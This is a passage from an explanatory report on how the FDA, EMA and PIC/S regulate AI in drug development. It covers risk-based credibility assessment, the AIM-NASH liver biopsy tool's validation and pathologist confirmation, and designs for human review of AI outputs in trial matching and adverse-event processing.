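The FDA took the main ideas in the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. These steps are the most original part of the framework for AI, because they require a company to describe the decision before it describes the software. The remaining steps are closer to ordinary good testing practice.

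### Rating the risk

Model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how bad the result of a wrong decision would be, given the severity and probability of the harm. The FDA rates them separately, and the consequence rating doesn't depend on how the company uses the model. A company can therefore lower a model's influence by adding other evidence, but it can't argue for a lower consequence rating because the model only contributed to the decision.

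The FDA illustrates this with two invented drugs:

| | Drug A, in a clinical trial | Drug B, in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants are at low enough risk to go home after a dose? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| What the AI does | Predicts each person's risk of a life-threatening reaction from baseline characteristics and laboratory values | Examines images of every vial for a wrong fill level |
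| Other evidence | None | The manufacturer measures the volume in a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

In earlier trials of Drug A, every participant spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. Some turned out to be at low risk, so the company wants to monitor such people at home. If the model wrongly puts somebody in the low-risk group, that person could have the reaction far from proper treatment, and nothing else in the company's proposal would catch the mistake.

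A wrong volume in a vial of Drug B can also hurt people, because a nurse may be unable to draw up the full dose. But the AI's output isn't the only basis for releasing a batch. If the manufacturer stopped measuring samples and relied on the images, the AI's influence would become high, and so would the risk, even with the same software.

The FDA gives no figures for Drug A, but invented ones can illustrate how a second source of evidence could help. Of 1,000 participants, 20 would have the reaction. If a model with 95% sensitivity is used to decide who goes home, 19 of them stay in hospital and one is sent home. The company then has a doctor assess everyone as well, and participants go home only if the doctor's assessment and the model's output both indicate low risk. If the doctor alone would spot 80% of the people in danger, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, the expected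 number of these 20 sent home falls from 1 to 0.2, or about one person in every five trials of this size.

That calculation assumes the doctor hasn't seen the model's answer. A doctor who has seen "low risk" might send home nine in ten of the people they would otherwise have kept in. The expected number sent home would then be 0.92, hardly better than with the model alone. The company could still argue for a lower influence rating because it has added a human assessment. The rating should depend on whether the other evidence is independent. Independence also matters for IQWiG's two readers, and the FDA specifies independent verification in the Drug B example.

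Even independent evidence may miss some of the faults the AI is meant to catch. If a pump slips and underfills a whole batch of Drug B, a sample of 50 vials will almost certainly reveal it. But if a fault affects one vial in 1,000, the sample has only about a 5% chance of containing even one bad vial. The manufacturer presumably wants AI to examine every vial because of scattered faults like these, and the AI is close to being the only check on them. A "low" rating for the AI's influence therefore seems right for batch-wide errors but too low for isolated ones.

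### What the company has to show

The FDA may ask for more evidence about a model when the risk is higher. It may want only minimal information about some low-risk models, but for a high-risk model it may want a full account of the inputs, outputs and design, the training data and training method, and how well the model performs on data not used in training.

Those test data need to be independent of the data used to build the model, and could come from a different trial or health system. The FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance figure. To show with 95% confidence that the model detects at least 95% of the people who would have the reaction to Drug A, the company needs to test the model on at least 59 such people without missing any. If 2% of participants react, that takes about 2,950 participants whose data weren't used to build the model. A company in the middle of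 developing a drug probably won't have that many to spare.

Where the context of use includes a "human in the loop", the FDA tells companies to evaluate how the person and the AI perform together, not just how the model performs. This one-sentence instruction may be the most useful in the guidance on human oversight. It matters for tools such as one that helps pathologists read liver biopsies. Testing the doctor and the model together would also reveal the doctor's deference in the Drug A example, because together they would miss nearly as many people as the model did alone.

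The requests for detail are easier to meet for a model that a company trained itself for one purpose than for a large language model bought from a technology firm. The FDA wants companies that use a pre-trained model to specify the dataset it was trained on, but firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish a full list of their training data. A company could still test such a model thoroughly on new cases, but it could not complete that part of the plan.

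The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with it before doing the work. At a minimum, they should bring the question, the context of use, the risk rating and a proposed set of tests. The final report may go into the application for approval or stay on file at the company for inspectors to request. When AI is used to monitor a drug's safety after it goes on sale, companies generally keep these documents on file, so the FDA may see them only if it asks.

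### When the evidence falls short

If the company or the FDA concludes that the model isn't credible enough for its risk, the company has five options. For Drug A they might look like this:

- It lowers the model's influence by adding other evidence, such as the doctor's independent assessment.
- It tests the model more rigorously, or adds more development data from earlier participants.
- It adds controls to reduce the risk, perhaps by having low-risk participants stay near the hospital overnight.
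- It tries a different modelling approach.
- It accepts that the model is inadequate for this use, and rejects or revises the context of use. Everyone might stay in hospital, with the model merely deciding whom nurses check most often.

Adding other evidence will often be the quickest option, but it can remove the reason for using AI. If a doctor must also approve sending a participant home, the participant is less likely to go, so the company will save fewer hospital beds. More testing keeps the benefit but may require more patients than are available so far. Revising the context of use seems underrated, since a model that isn't safe enough for deciding who goes home could still be very good at identifying which participants nurses should check.

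An adequate model can also become inadequate. For example, if a supplier changes the glass in a factory's vials, software that once read images of the vials correctly may start to make mistakes. The FDA calls this data drift, and wants manufacturers to monitor performance, set triggers for retesting and evaluate any change to the model. Manufacturers keep the detailed plan for this work in their quality system and put a summary in the application. The problem is smaller for a single trial, because the FDA typically assesses output that the model produced at one point in time.

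### Still a draft

The guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists drug guidance for 2026, includes no final guidance on AI up to 20 October, and the drug centre's page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, describes the guidance as a draft. Companies have not waited for final guidance before using AI. The centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023.

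Staff changes may have slowed the work. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left by July 2026. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority for the agency, which also has its own AI tools. Tala Fakhouri, who was the drug centre's contact for the draft when it came out, thought it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide effort.

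In July the drug centre added further guidance to its agenda, on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*). The agenda lists 85 documents, and the centre isn't obliged to issue any of them. In November the FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority. Under an executive order, the agency now calls AI "super intelligence", so the final version may have a different title.

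### Ten principles shared with Europe

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the EMA released ten principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence about drugs. The EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) fits them on two pages. In brief:

1. AI should align with ethical and human-centric values.
2. Validation, safeguards and oversight should be in proportion to the context of use and the model risk.
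3. AI should meet the relevant legal, ethical, technical, scientific, cybersecurity and regulatory standards.
4. Each AI technology should have a clear context of use.
5. People with expertise in both the AI and its context of use should be involved throughout.
6. Developers and users should document data sources, processing and analytical decisions so that others can trace and verify them, and should protect sensitive data.
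7. Developers should follow good engineering practice and use suitable data, with attention to whether people can interpret and explain the results.
8. Tests should cover the complete system, including how people and the AI interact.
9. Organisations should monitor the AI on a schedule and re-evaluate it periodically.
10. Users and patients should get clear information, in plain language, about what the AI is for, how well it performs and where its limits are.

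None of the ten principles requires a person to review an AI output. A company could fairly describe a fully automated system as "human-centric" if it protects patients well. The principles that bear on human judgement do so indirectly. Under the fifth, the team that builds and tests the model for Drug A would include a doctor who knows the reaction, because a data scientist may not realise that a slightly abnormal liver result matters. Under the tenth, the doctor at the bedside would learn that the model's data included few participants over 75, which is a reason to overrule the model for an 80-year-old.

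The eighth principle applies the FDA's point about testing people and AI together to European applications as well. A company that claims a reviewer will catch the model's errors should measure how many the reviewer catches. NICE also wants a human in the loop, but doesn't ask anyone to test how well that person catches errors.

The principles don't have the force of guidance. The law firm McGuireWoods describes them as a signal of future rules from the FDA and EMA. RAPS's *DIA* reports that officials from both agencies said at an industry conference in June 2026 that international collaboration was influencing AI policy. The agencies are agreeing a glossary of about 50 terms, which could save companies from writing two definitions of "validation". Many computer scientists use that word for the stage at which developers tune a model, but the FDA avoids using it that way.

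### The EMA's earlier paper

The EMA had already set out its thinking in its *Reflection paper on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). It finalized the text after reviewing 1,342 comments, according to Citeline's *EMA Finalizes AI In Medicines Paper After Reviewing 1,342 Comments*. Like the principles, the paper is risk-based and non-binding, but it is much more specific about individual uses.

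It also starts earlier than the FDA's draft, covering drug discovery through to the period after approval. The EMA regards discovery as mostly low-risk, largely for the reason suggested above, unless the results become part of the evidence for approval. The FDA combines influence with consequence, while the EMA assesses the risk to patients and the impact on the regulator's decision separately. The two approaches would usually agree. The Drug A model scores highly on patient risk even if the regulator never relies on its predictions to judge the drug, because participants could die during the trial.

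The two agencies differ most over writing. The EMA expects close human supervision when companies use AI to draft or translate product information, such as the leaflet in the box, because language models can produce plausible text that is wrong or incomplete. The FDA's draft guidance doesn't cover using AI to write submissions unless this affects safety, quality or the reliability of results. The EMA's position seems better because a competent reader can easily spot a wrong dose in a leaflet, and an unchecked one could harm somebody.

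For the late-stage trials that test whether a drug works, the EMA wants companies to lock their models before anyone opens the trial data, and it doesn't accept models that keep learning during the trial. If analysts could adjust a model after seeing the results, they might choose the version that favoured the drug, perhaps without meaning to.

The EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of its data steering group, list more detailed European guidance in progress on clinical development, computer systems in trials, and safety monitoring. In a survey about the safety monitoring document, regulators and companies rated human oversight as the most critical topic to address. Consultation on that document is due in the second quarter of 2027.

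### A stricter rule for factories

In July 2025, European regulators drafted an AI annex to the detailed rules for drug manufacturing, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP). *Annex 22*, as published by PIC/S (an international scheme for cooperation between medicines inspectorates), applies to AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft calls these applications critical, and the Drug B camera system would be one of them.

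For critical applications, the draft permits only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI and large language models. This restriction makes some sense, because if a system always gives the same answer for a particular vial, a test on 5,000 vials is good evidence of how it will handle the next one. If its answers vary, inspectors also need to know how often its answer for the same vial changes. But a fixed model can be wrong in the same way every time, so repeatable outputs aren't necessarily accurate.

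Generative AI may still help with non-critical work, such as drafting training material, as long as a qualified person is always responsible for checking that its outputs suit the purpose.

PIC/S is more specific than the FDA or the EMA about what a human reviewer adds. A manufacturer may test a model less if its output is only advice to a human operator, who makes the decision. The manufacturer then has to document the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and performance as it would for any other manual job, and keep records of the review. The operator may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how little the model was tested.

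The draft treats human oversight as work that can go wrong, while many AI policies treat it as a reassurance. But it doesn't explain how to monitor an operator. How often the operator is right is a poor measure, because if the AI is right about 999 vials in 1,000, an operator who always agrees with it will be right just as often. The manufacturer would have to include some vials known to be bad, show them to the operator as ones the AI had marked "accept", and count how many the operator rejects.

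Manufacturers must also set acceptance criteria before testing begins, and an expert in the process must be responsible for them. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the AI replaces, so someone has to measure that process first. The measurement may show that the factory's human inspectors miss a lot.

The exclusion of generative AI may not last. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban and preferred rules based on risk. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA's group of manufacturing inspectors, told O'Connell (2026) in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* that the drafting group would consider such a change. Acceptance would then depend on a model's impact on quality and safety, and on how well a manufacturer can reduce the risk, instead of on whether the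 model's output varies.

The EMA held a workshop on this on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The workshop questions in the EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* focus on guardrails, which are controls that block, contain or flag bad outputs. The agency asked how reliably guardrails catch hallucinations, how much human oversight is still needed with guardrails in place, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough. According to the June minutes, the final annex is due to be published in early 2027.

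Dropping the ban might change less than companies hope. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points to other requirements in the draft that language models struggle to meet. A manufacturer has to show that its test data were not in the training data, which it can't do without knowing what the training data were. It also has to record which features led to a decision, but a language model's explanation of its answer may be made up afterwards. The manufacturer should also use confidence scores to hold back doubtful answers, but the probability a language model assigns to a word isn't the probability that the statement is true.

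The training-data problem looks the easiest to solve. A manufacturer could photograph new vials after the model's release and test the model on them, and the draft already accepts test data captured after training. The problem with explanations is harder to solve.

### Who decides what is adequate

Neither regulator sets a numerical threshold that a model has to reach. The FDA wants stricter acceptance criteria for high-risk models but doesn't say how strict. It also describes rating risk as a matter of expertise and judgement between the company and the agency. A company proposes criteria, FDA staff respond, and the two sides settle them in meetings. The framework can therefore look like an orderly way of negotiating what "adequate" means.

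This has drawbacks. Two companies with similar models could face different demands from different review teams. A company that has spent two years on a model will argue for criteria it expects the model to meet. Outsiders may never learn what the company and the regulator agreed, especially if the credibility report stays in the company's files. The principles don't prevent any of this, because "proportionate" and "fit-for-use" can describe a test on 20 patients or on 2,000.

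Regulators reply that the uses are too varied and change too quickly for fixed numbers. A summary of a meeting between the EMA and industry (EMA, 2026) adds that regulation should enable responsible innovation without administrative burdens that hinder it. That position is easy for an agency to take and welcome to companies. The variety of uses is a strong argument against fixed numbers. A sensitivity of 95% would be excellent for predicting a mild rash, but for Drug A it would mean sending home one in 20 of the people in danger.

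A sensible general rule can give the wrong answer. PIC/S requires AI to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If the FDA applied this rule to Drug A, no model could pass, because the current process keeps everyone in hospital and so never sends home anyone in danger. But that process also keeps 980 people in hospital for a day each to protect 20. Whether sparing the 980 that stay is worth a small added risk is a value judgement, and the people who make it should know the risk and be able to explain why they accepted it.

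So the regulators are probably right not to publish one threshold for every use, but each threshold should still be set before the results are in. A company could propose a figure for its own context of use, justify it by the harm an error would do, and get the FDA's response before running the test. The FDA's early meetings already allow for this, and PIC/S would require something close to it in factories.

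The FDA could solve much of the remaining problem by publishing its assessments of AI models. It already publishes its reviews of many approved drugs, and could add the context of use, risk rating, agreed criterion and result for any AI model that mattered to the decision. The next company with a model like Drug A's would then have a precedent to follow, and an HTA body that later received the same trial data could see how much of the data depended on AI.

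## Expert confirmation of AI readings in clinical trials and drug safety

The FDA wants companies to test how well a person and an AI model perform together. PathAI has done this for AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in drug trials. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) gives results for the AI alone, for pathologists alone and for the two together, so readers can work out what the pathologist's confirmation adds. Experts also confirm AI outputs when companies recruit patients for trials and process reports of side effects, but there is much less evidence about how well that works.

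### Why pathologists disagree about liver biopsies

AIM-NASH is for trials in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a severe fatty liver disease that doctors used to call NASH. Fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring, which can lead to liver failure or cancer. To judge how bad the disease is, a pathologist examines two stained slides of liver tissue and gives four scores:

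| Feature | What the pathologist looks for | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat in the liver cells | 0–3 |
| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of inflammatory cells | 0–3 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0–2 |
| Fibrosis | Scarring | 0–4, where 4 is cirrhosis |

The first three scores add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. Many trials accept only patients with an activity score of at least 4, at least one point for each feature, and stage 2 or 3 fibrosis. Patients have another biopsy later, and the endpoint may be whether their fibrosis has improved by at least one stage. A difference of one point can therefore decide whether a patient gets into the trial and whether the drug appears to have helped.

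Pathologists often differ by that much. In one of PathAI's studies, three liver specialists looked for ballooning in the same 160 small areas of tissue and found it in 44%, 58% and 69% of the areas. One specialist counted a group of cells as ballooned that the other two did not. Davison and colleagues (2020), whose results the EMA considered close to a worst case, found that pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage only 51% of the time. Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings, and training has not solved the problem. In published figures that the EMA cites, they repeated their own fibrosis stage in 72% of cases and their own inflammation grade in 55%.

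Random errors of this kind make an effective drug look less effective. Suppose that 40% of patients on a drug and 20% of those on placebo really improve, and that readings are right for 80% of the patients who improve and 80% of those who don't. The trial will report improvement in 44% of the drug group and 32% of the placebo group, so a benefit of 20 percentage points will look like 12. An HTA body that uses the trial's results will also underestimate the benefit.

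Trials usually reduce these errors by having two pathologists read each biopsy and a third settle disagreements. PathAI proposes replacing this panel with AIM-NASH and one pathologist.

### How the pathologist accepts or rejects a reading

AIM-NASH works from digital scans of the slides. Its first set of models labels each pixel, for example as fat or scar tissue. PathAI trained these models on about 116,000 annotations by 76 pathologists. A second set turns the pattern of labels into the four scores. PathAI trained it on scores from ten pathologists and had it estimate each pathologist's tendency to score high or low, so that the final tool could leave those tendencies out.

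The pathologist sees the slides, the AI's scores and optional coloured overlays that mark what the AI found. They first decide whether the sample is good enough to score and whether it shows signs of another disease. They then accept or reject each score.

A pathologist accepts the AI's score if their own score would be within one point of it. If the difference is two points or more, the pathologist rejects the AI's score and the case goes to a second pathologist for a consensus review. If the two can't agree, the first pathologist's score stands.

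PathAI wants to stop individual pathologists from bringing back the inconsistency that the tool is meant to remove. This aim is reasonable, but it means a pathologist who sees stage 1 fibrosis has to accept an AI reading of stage 2. In many trials, this would admit a patient the pathologist considers ineligible.

### What the validation studies found

The main validation study used 1,501 biopsies from three completed trials. A pair of expert pathologists set the reference score for each biopsy, with a third to break ties. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies without AI, and at least three of them read each one. Another six scored the biopsies with the help of the AI tool AIM-NASH, producing one final AI-assisted reading per biopsy.

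PathAI measured agreement with the reference by weighted kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Larger disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The AI-assisted readings would pass if PathAI could show that they were no more than 0.1 worse than the unaided ones. The EMA also reports results for AIM-NASH without a pathologist:

| Feature | Pathologists alone | AI alone | AI with a pathologist |
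|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The AI-assisted readings passed for all four features. They were clearly better than unaided readings for inflammation and ballooning, the features on which pathologists disagree most, and about the same for fat and scarring.

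The EMA pointed out that a panel was a more relevant comparison than single pathologists, because AIM-NASH would replace a panel. PathAI therefore combined the unaided readings of each biopsy into a panel score. AI-assisted readings agreed with the reference slightly less well than this panel did, but the difference was within the margin of 0.1. PathAI (2025) summarises this result generously in its press release, describing the tool as being as accurate as a consensus of pathologists.

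The same release calls the algorithm 100% repeatable, which is true if it is run again on the same image. AIM-NASH gave the same score 93–96% of the time when technicians rescanned the same slides on different days, and 85–91% of the time when three sites scanned them. Pairs of pathologists agreed much less often, on 45–70% of scores. But for scans from different sites, three of the four features missed PathAI's target of agreement significantly above 85%.

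PathAI ran the validation and recruited the pathologists who set the reference scores. It also employs Wack, the corresponding author of a preprint of the study, which *Nature Medicine* later published as *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (2024). Some of the evidence doesn't depend on pathologists' opinions. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, the tool's developers found that its finer-grained measurements predicted how long patients with stage 3 or 4 fibrosis went without disease progression. But those measurements are not the scores that a pathologist confirms in a trial.

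PathAI also ran AIM-NASH without a pathologist on biopsies from finished trials. In one trial of pegbelfermin, the AI's scores showed a statistically significant effect where the original pathologists' scores had not, so the choice of reader can affect whether a trial succeeds. In a trial of semaglutide, the AI's scores made the lower doses look less effective than the pathologists' scores had. The main conclusion stayed the same in two trials of resmetirom. The EMA found it reassuring that the differences went in both directions, which suggests that the tool doesn't systematically favour drugs.

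### The weakness at stage 1

AI-assisted readings did worse than unaided readings on early fibrosis, which the average for fibrosis does not show. According to PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, written answers to questions from the EMA, AI-assisted readings identified only 34.7% of the biopsies that the reference panel had put at stage 1, while unaided pathologists identified 60.0%.

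AI-assisted readings of 170 stage 1 biopsies put 59 at stage 1, 34 at stage 0, 62 at stage 2 and 15 at stage 3. In a trial for patients at stages 2 and 3, 77 of the 170 would therefore have been wrongly judged to meet the fibrosis criterion.

PathAI noted that AI-assisted readings put about the same number of biopsies at stages 2 and 3 as the reference panel did, 944 compared with 943. But PathAI's figures show that the AI-assisted readings included 140 biopsies that the panel had put at other stages and left out 139 that it had put at stages 2 or 3. These errors almost cancel in the total, as errors in a cost-effectiveness model can, but each one could wrongly admit a patient to a trial or exclude one.

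PathAI points out that the reference panel will also have made mistakes, so some of these disagreements may not be errors by the AI. When PathAI compared biopsies taken before and after treatment in two trials, the share of patients whose fibrosis improved was similar with AI-assisted readings. The EMA accepted this, but thought it debatable whether the result for stage 1 was due to chance.

### The terms set by the EMA and the FDA

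The EMA's committee adopted its opinion in February 2025. It was the committee's first on a method based on AI, and means that it can accept evidence from AIM-NASH as scientifically valid in future applications, according to the VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease*, a repost of the agency's announcement. The EMA attached several conditions and recommendations:

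- The context of use is limited to phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, where one central pathologist may use AIM-NASH to select patients and judge outcomes.
- Laboratories should scan the slides with one particular model of scanner.
- The opinion covers the current, locked version. A drug company that uses AIM-NASH has to document any later changes, even minor ones, in its application for approval, and major changes may require a new qualification.
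- Drug companies should plan an analysis of whether a drug's effect looks different when people, instead of AIM-NASH, score the rejected slides.
- PathAI will keep monitoring the tool. It will track disagreements of one and two points, and compare a selection of cases with expert consensus.

The EMA acknowledges that there is still no satisfactory way to manage AI models whose performance declines over time. Because all the validation data came from the United States, it also recommends including pathologists from other countries in any further validation.

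The FDA (2025) qualified AIM-NASH on 8 December 2025, the first time it had qualified an AI tool for drug development. The FDA says that AI-assisted readings matched expert consensus about as closely as individual pathologists' readings did, which is a more modest description of the evidence than PathAI's. According to PathAI, which has renamed the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist, drug companies can now use it for the qualified purpose without submitting the evidence for it again. Neither qualification covers diagnosing patients in ordinary care.

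Qualification saves each company having to validate AIM-NASH for itself. But several competing drugs may then depend on readings from the same tool, so a fault in it could affect all of their trials.

### What the pathologist's confirmation adds

The FDA says pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". In the main validation study, their review barely changed the average result. Agreement with the reference rose by 0.001 to 0.003 for three of the features and by 0.017 for fibrosis, which is small enough to be due to chance.

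This is partly because of the acceptance rule, which kept the AI's score when the pathologists differed from it by one point. They differed by one point in 15–22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in only 0.3–1.8%. A report that pathologists accepted more than 98% of the AI's readings would be accurate, but it would hide that they would have scored many of those cases differently.

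The rule probably improves accuracy for ballooning and inflammation, because the AI agrees with the expert panel much more closely than a single pathologist does. It probably reduces accuracy for stage 1 fibrosis, because unaided pathologists did better than AI-assisted ones at that stage and the rule prevents pathologists from correcting an AI reading that is one stage too high.

The pathologists also did not catch every large error. They disagreed with the AI by two stages on fibrosis in 1.8% of cases, or about 26 of the 1,429 biopsies with a final comparison. According to PathAI's figures, 32 of the final readings were still at least two stages from the reference. Even if all 26 objections were right and led to a correction, the pathologists would have caught only 26 of 58 large errors, or 45%. The true share could be lower, or it could be higher if the reference panel was wrong about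 some of the 32.

Pathologists who used AIM-NASH agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a kappa for fibrosis of at least 0.91, compared with 0.09 to 0.74 for pairs of unaided pathologists. This consistency is useful in a trial, but it is weak evidence that the scores are right, because the pathologists had all seen the same AI reading and had to accept it unless their own scores differed from it by two points.

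Pathologists may contribute most before the scoring. In the validation study, they judged that up to 4% of slides could not be scored, while the AI failed on only seven slides, because the images were blurry. PathAI also lists cases missing from its training data, including unfamiliar marks on slides, tissue from other organs and biopsies broken into many pieces. The EMA considered these gaps relatively unimportant because a qualified pathologist would always be involved. It made a similar argument when the coloured overlays narrowly failed their accuracy test for ballooning.

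That makes the pathologist an important safeguard, but none of the validation studies in the EMA's opinion deliberately included wrong scores to test whether pathologists would reject them. As with the operator who checks vials in a factory, a high acceptance rate could therefore mean either that the AI is nearly always right or that the pathologists aren't looking closely.

### Matching patients to trials

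AIM-NASH can help decide whether a patient is eligible only after the patient has been found and had a biopsy, but AI can also help find patients. A matching tool extracts age, diagnosis, laboratory results and similar facts from health records, including doctors' free-text notes, and compares them with a trial's eligibility criteria. It can list suitable trials for a patient or possible patients for a trial. An investigator checks each match before the patient joins the trial.

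The need is greatest in cancer research, where 20–40% of trials stop early because they recruit too slowly, according to Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*. They cite a meta-analysis of ten studies, with more than 50,000 patients, in which AI tools reached over 80% accuracy, sensitivity and specificity when compared with people screening the same patients. However, they say researchers have not adequately studied how the tools affect recruitment and doctors' workload, or how much time they save.

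Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, 100 of them from patients eligible for a trial. A screening tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 80 of the eligible patients and 1,980 of the others. An investigator who read all 2,060 flagged records would find 80 eligible patients, compared with about 21 in the same number of records chosen at random. The tool would almost quadruple the number of patients found for the same amount of reading, but 96% of its suggestions would be wrong.

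The investigator's check is well suited to catching those wrong suggestions because the investigator can compare each patient's record with the written criteria. Trial staff also examine and test patients before giving them the drug, so they have several more chances to catch a mistaken match. Catching these mistakes matters because some criteria exist for safety, such as those that exclude people with poor kidney function from a trial of a drug that the kidneys clear.

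As in abstract screening, this check can't find the 20 eligible patients the tool missed, so someone would have to sample the records it didn't flag. Missing those patients at random would only slow the trial down. It would be worse if the tool tended to miss patients whose notes were short or in another language, because the trial would then recruit fewer of them and provide less evidence about how the drug works in people like them. Knapen and colleagues call for more validation across sexes, ages and ethnic groups, and across hospitals with different record systems.

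### Processing reports of side effects

During a drug's trials and after its approval, companies collect reports of adverse events, which are harmful or unwanted events in people who took the drug, whether or not the drug caused them. The reports come from doctors, patients, published papers and other sources, and many are free text. Monitoring these reports is called pharmacovigilance.

Staff first check that a report identifies a patient, a drug, an event and somebody who reported it. They look for duplicates, because a patient and a doctor may both report the same event. They translate the description into a standard medical term, so that "the room was spinning" becomes "vertigo". They also decide whether the event was serious, such as a death or a hospital admission, because serious reports have shorter deadlines. AI can help with all of these steps.

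A safety physician then judges whether the drug could have caused the event. They consider how soon it began after the first dose, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and what else could explain it. If a patient's liver failed two weeks after they started a new drug, but they had also taken an overdose of paracetamol, the physician has to weigh the two explanations. AI can put the dates in order and list the other drugs, but the cause isn't recorded in the report.

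The physician's review depends on the earlier steps. If the AI codes liver failure as an abnormal blood test and marks the report as not serious, a physician may see it late or never. If it wrongly merges two patients' reports as duplicates, the physician sees only one case.

There is little evidence on how well AI detects harmful drug effects in practice. Knapen and colleagues describe a 2025 review that found only seven studies of AI tools for this purpose in electronic health records. The tools did better than searches limited to the structured parts of the records, but the studies varied widely and few tools were in routine use.

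The working groups of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) bring together regulators, drug companies and academics. In *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), one of these groups recommends a risk-based approach, in which an AI system gets more oversight and testing when its errors could do more harm. The group's other principles are human oversight, validity and robustness, transparency, data privacy, fairness and equity, and clear governance and accountability.

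Under a risk-based approach, a tool that suggests a medical term for a person to confirm would need less testing than one that removes duplicate reports on its own. The person can reject a bad suggestion, but a report removed by mistake is unlikely to be noticed.

### Why average accuracy misleads for rare events

Suppose a company receives 100,000 reports in a year, of which 50 describe acute liver failure. An AI tool that codes 99.9% of all the reports correctly makes 100 errors. If 25 of those errors are in the liver failure reports, the tool has missed half of those reports despite its overall accuracy of 99.9%.

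Errors could plausibly concentrate in rare events, because a tool has seen few examples of them during training. Miscoding 25 of 20,000 headache reports would hardly matter, but a safety team may start to investigate a rare event after a handful of similar reports, so losing two out of four could delay a warning by months.

A random test set doesn't solve this problem, because a sample of 1,000 reports would contain only half a case of liver failure on average. Most such samples would provide almost no evidence of how well the tool detects it. The company needs to collect known cases from earlier years or other drugs and report the tool's sensitivity for each important event separately. As with the FDA's Drug A, showing a sensitivity of at least 95% would take 59 or more known cases.

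### Three ways to review AI outputs

A company can have people review every AI output, review only the outputs that the system flags, or check a sample afterwards. To compare these three designs using invented figures, suppose the AI sorts 100,000 reports into urgent and routine, and wrongly marks 100 serious reports as routine.

| Design | Reports read | Errors found | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
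| Review every output | 100,000 | 50 | Believable errors that a reviewer accepts |
| Review flagged outputs | 5,000 | 48 | Errors the AI makes with high confidence |
| Sample afterwards | 1,000 | 1 | Most individual errors, especially rare ones |

**Reviewing every output** gives a person the chance to catch any error, but they may still miss some. The table's figures are based on reviewers noticing half of the errors. The pathologists noticed slightly less than half at most, if the reference panel was right. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that automation bias is a real risk with only one error in every 1,000 reports. Reviewers who read only the AI's summary will also miss anything it leaves out, such as a second adverse event near the end of a long letter.

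**Reviewing flagged outputs** concentrates people's attention on doubtful cases. The table assumes that 60 of the 100 errors are in flagged reports and that reviewers catch 80% of those because they know there is a reason to look. They find almost as many errors as in a full review, with a twentieth of the reading. But nobody reads the reports containing the other 40 errors. If an AI tool consistently misinterprets a phrase that patients use for chest pain, it may assign high confidence to that reading every time, so those reports may never be flagged.

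Fixed rules can help, such as sending every report of a death to a physician. However, a rule that relies on the AI's coding will miss any death the AI didn't record, so it would be safer to search the original text for words such as "died" as well.

**Sampling afterwards** corrects very few errors. A random sample of 1,000 reports has a 63% chance of containing at least one of the 100 errors, and about a 10% chance if there are only ten. Sampling also comes too late for a trial participant who has already received the drug, or a report whose deadline has passed. Its main use is to measure how well the system is working. If the error rate rose from 0.1% to 1% after a software update, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from one to ten, and somebody would probably notice.

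These designs work better together. In drug safety, a physician could review every report that the AI or a text search flags as possibly serious, other staff could review those the AI is unsure about, and someone could check a random sample of the rest. The company should also occasionally add known serious cases to the routine reports, because a random sample will contain too few serious cases.

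AIM-NASH already combines all three checks. A pathologist sees every reading, disagreements of two points go to a second pathologist, and PathAI later compares some cases with expert consensus. Only the comparison with consensus is likely to reveal one-stage errors in early fibrosis, because the acceptance rule permits them in the other two checks. PathAI plans to collect extra cases at stages 0 and 1 to look for these errors, but the patients concerned may already be in a trial.

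In the validation study, the reference panel assigned stage 0 or 1 to about a fifth of the biopsies that AI-assisted readings put at stage 2. A trial sponsor could catch more of these errors before enrolment by having a second pathologist score the stage 2 biopsies without seeing the AI's reading. In the validation study, this would have meant rereading 296 of the 1,429 biopsies.

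## How regulators and assessment bodies check their own AI tools

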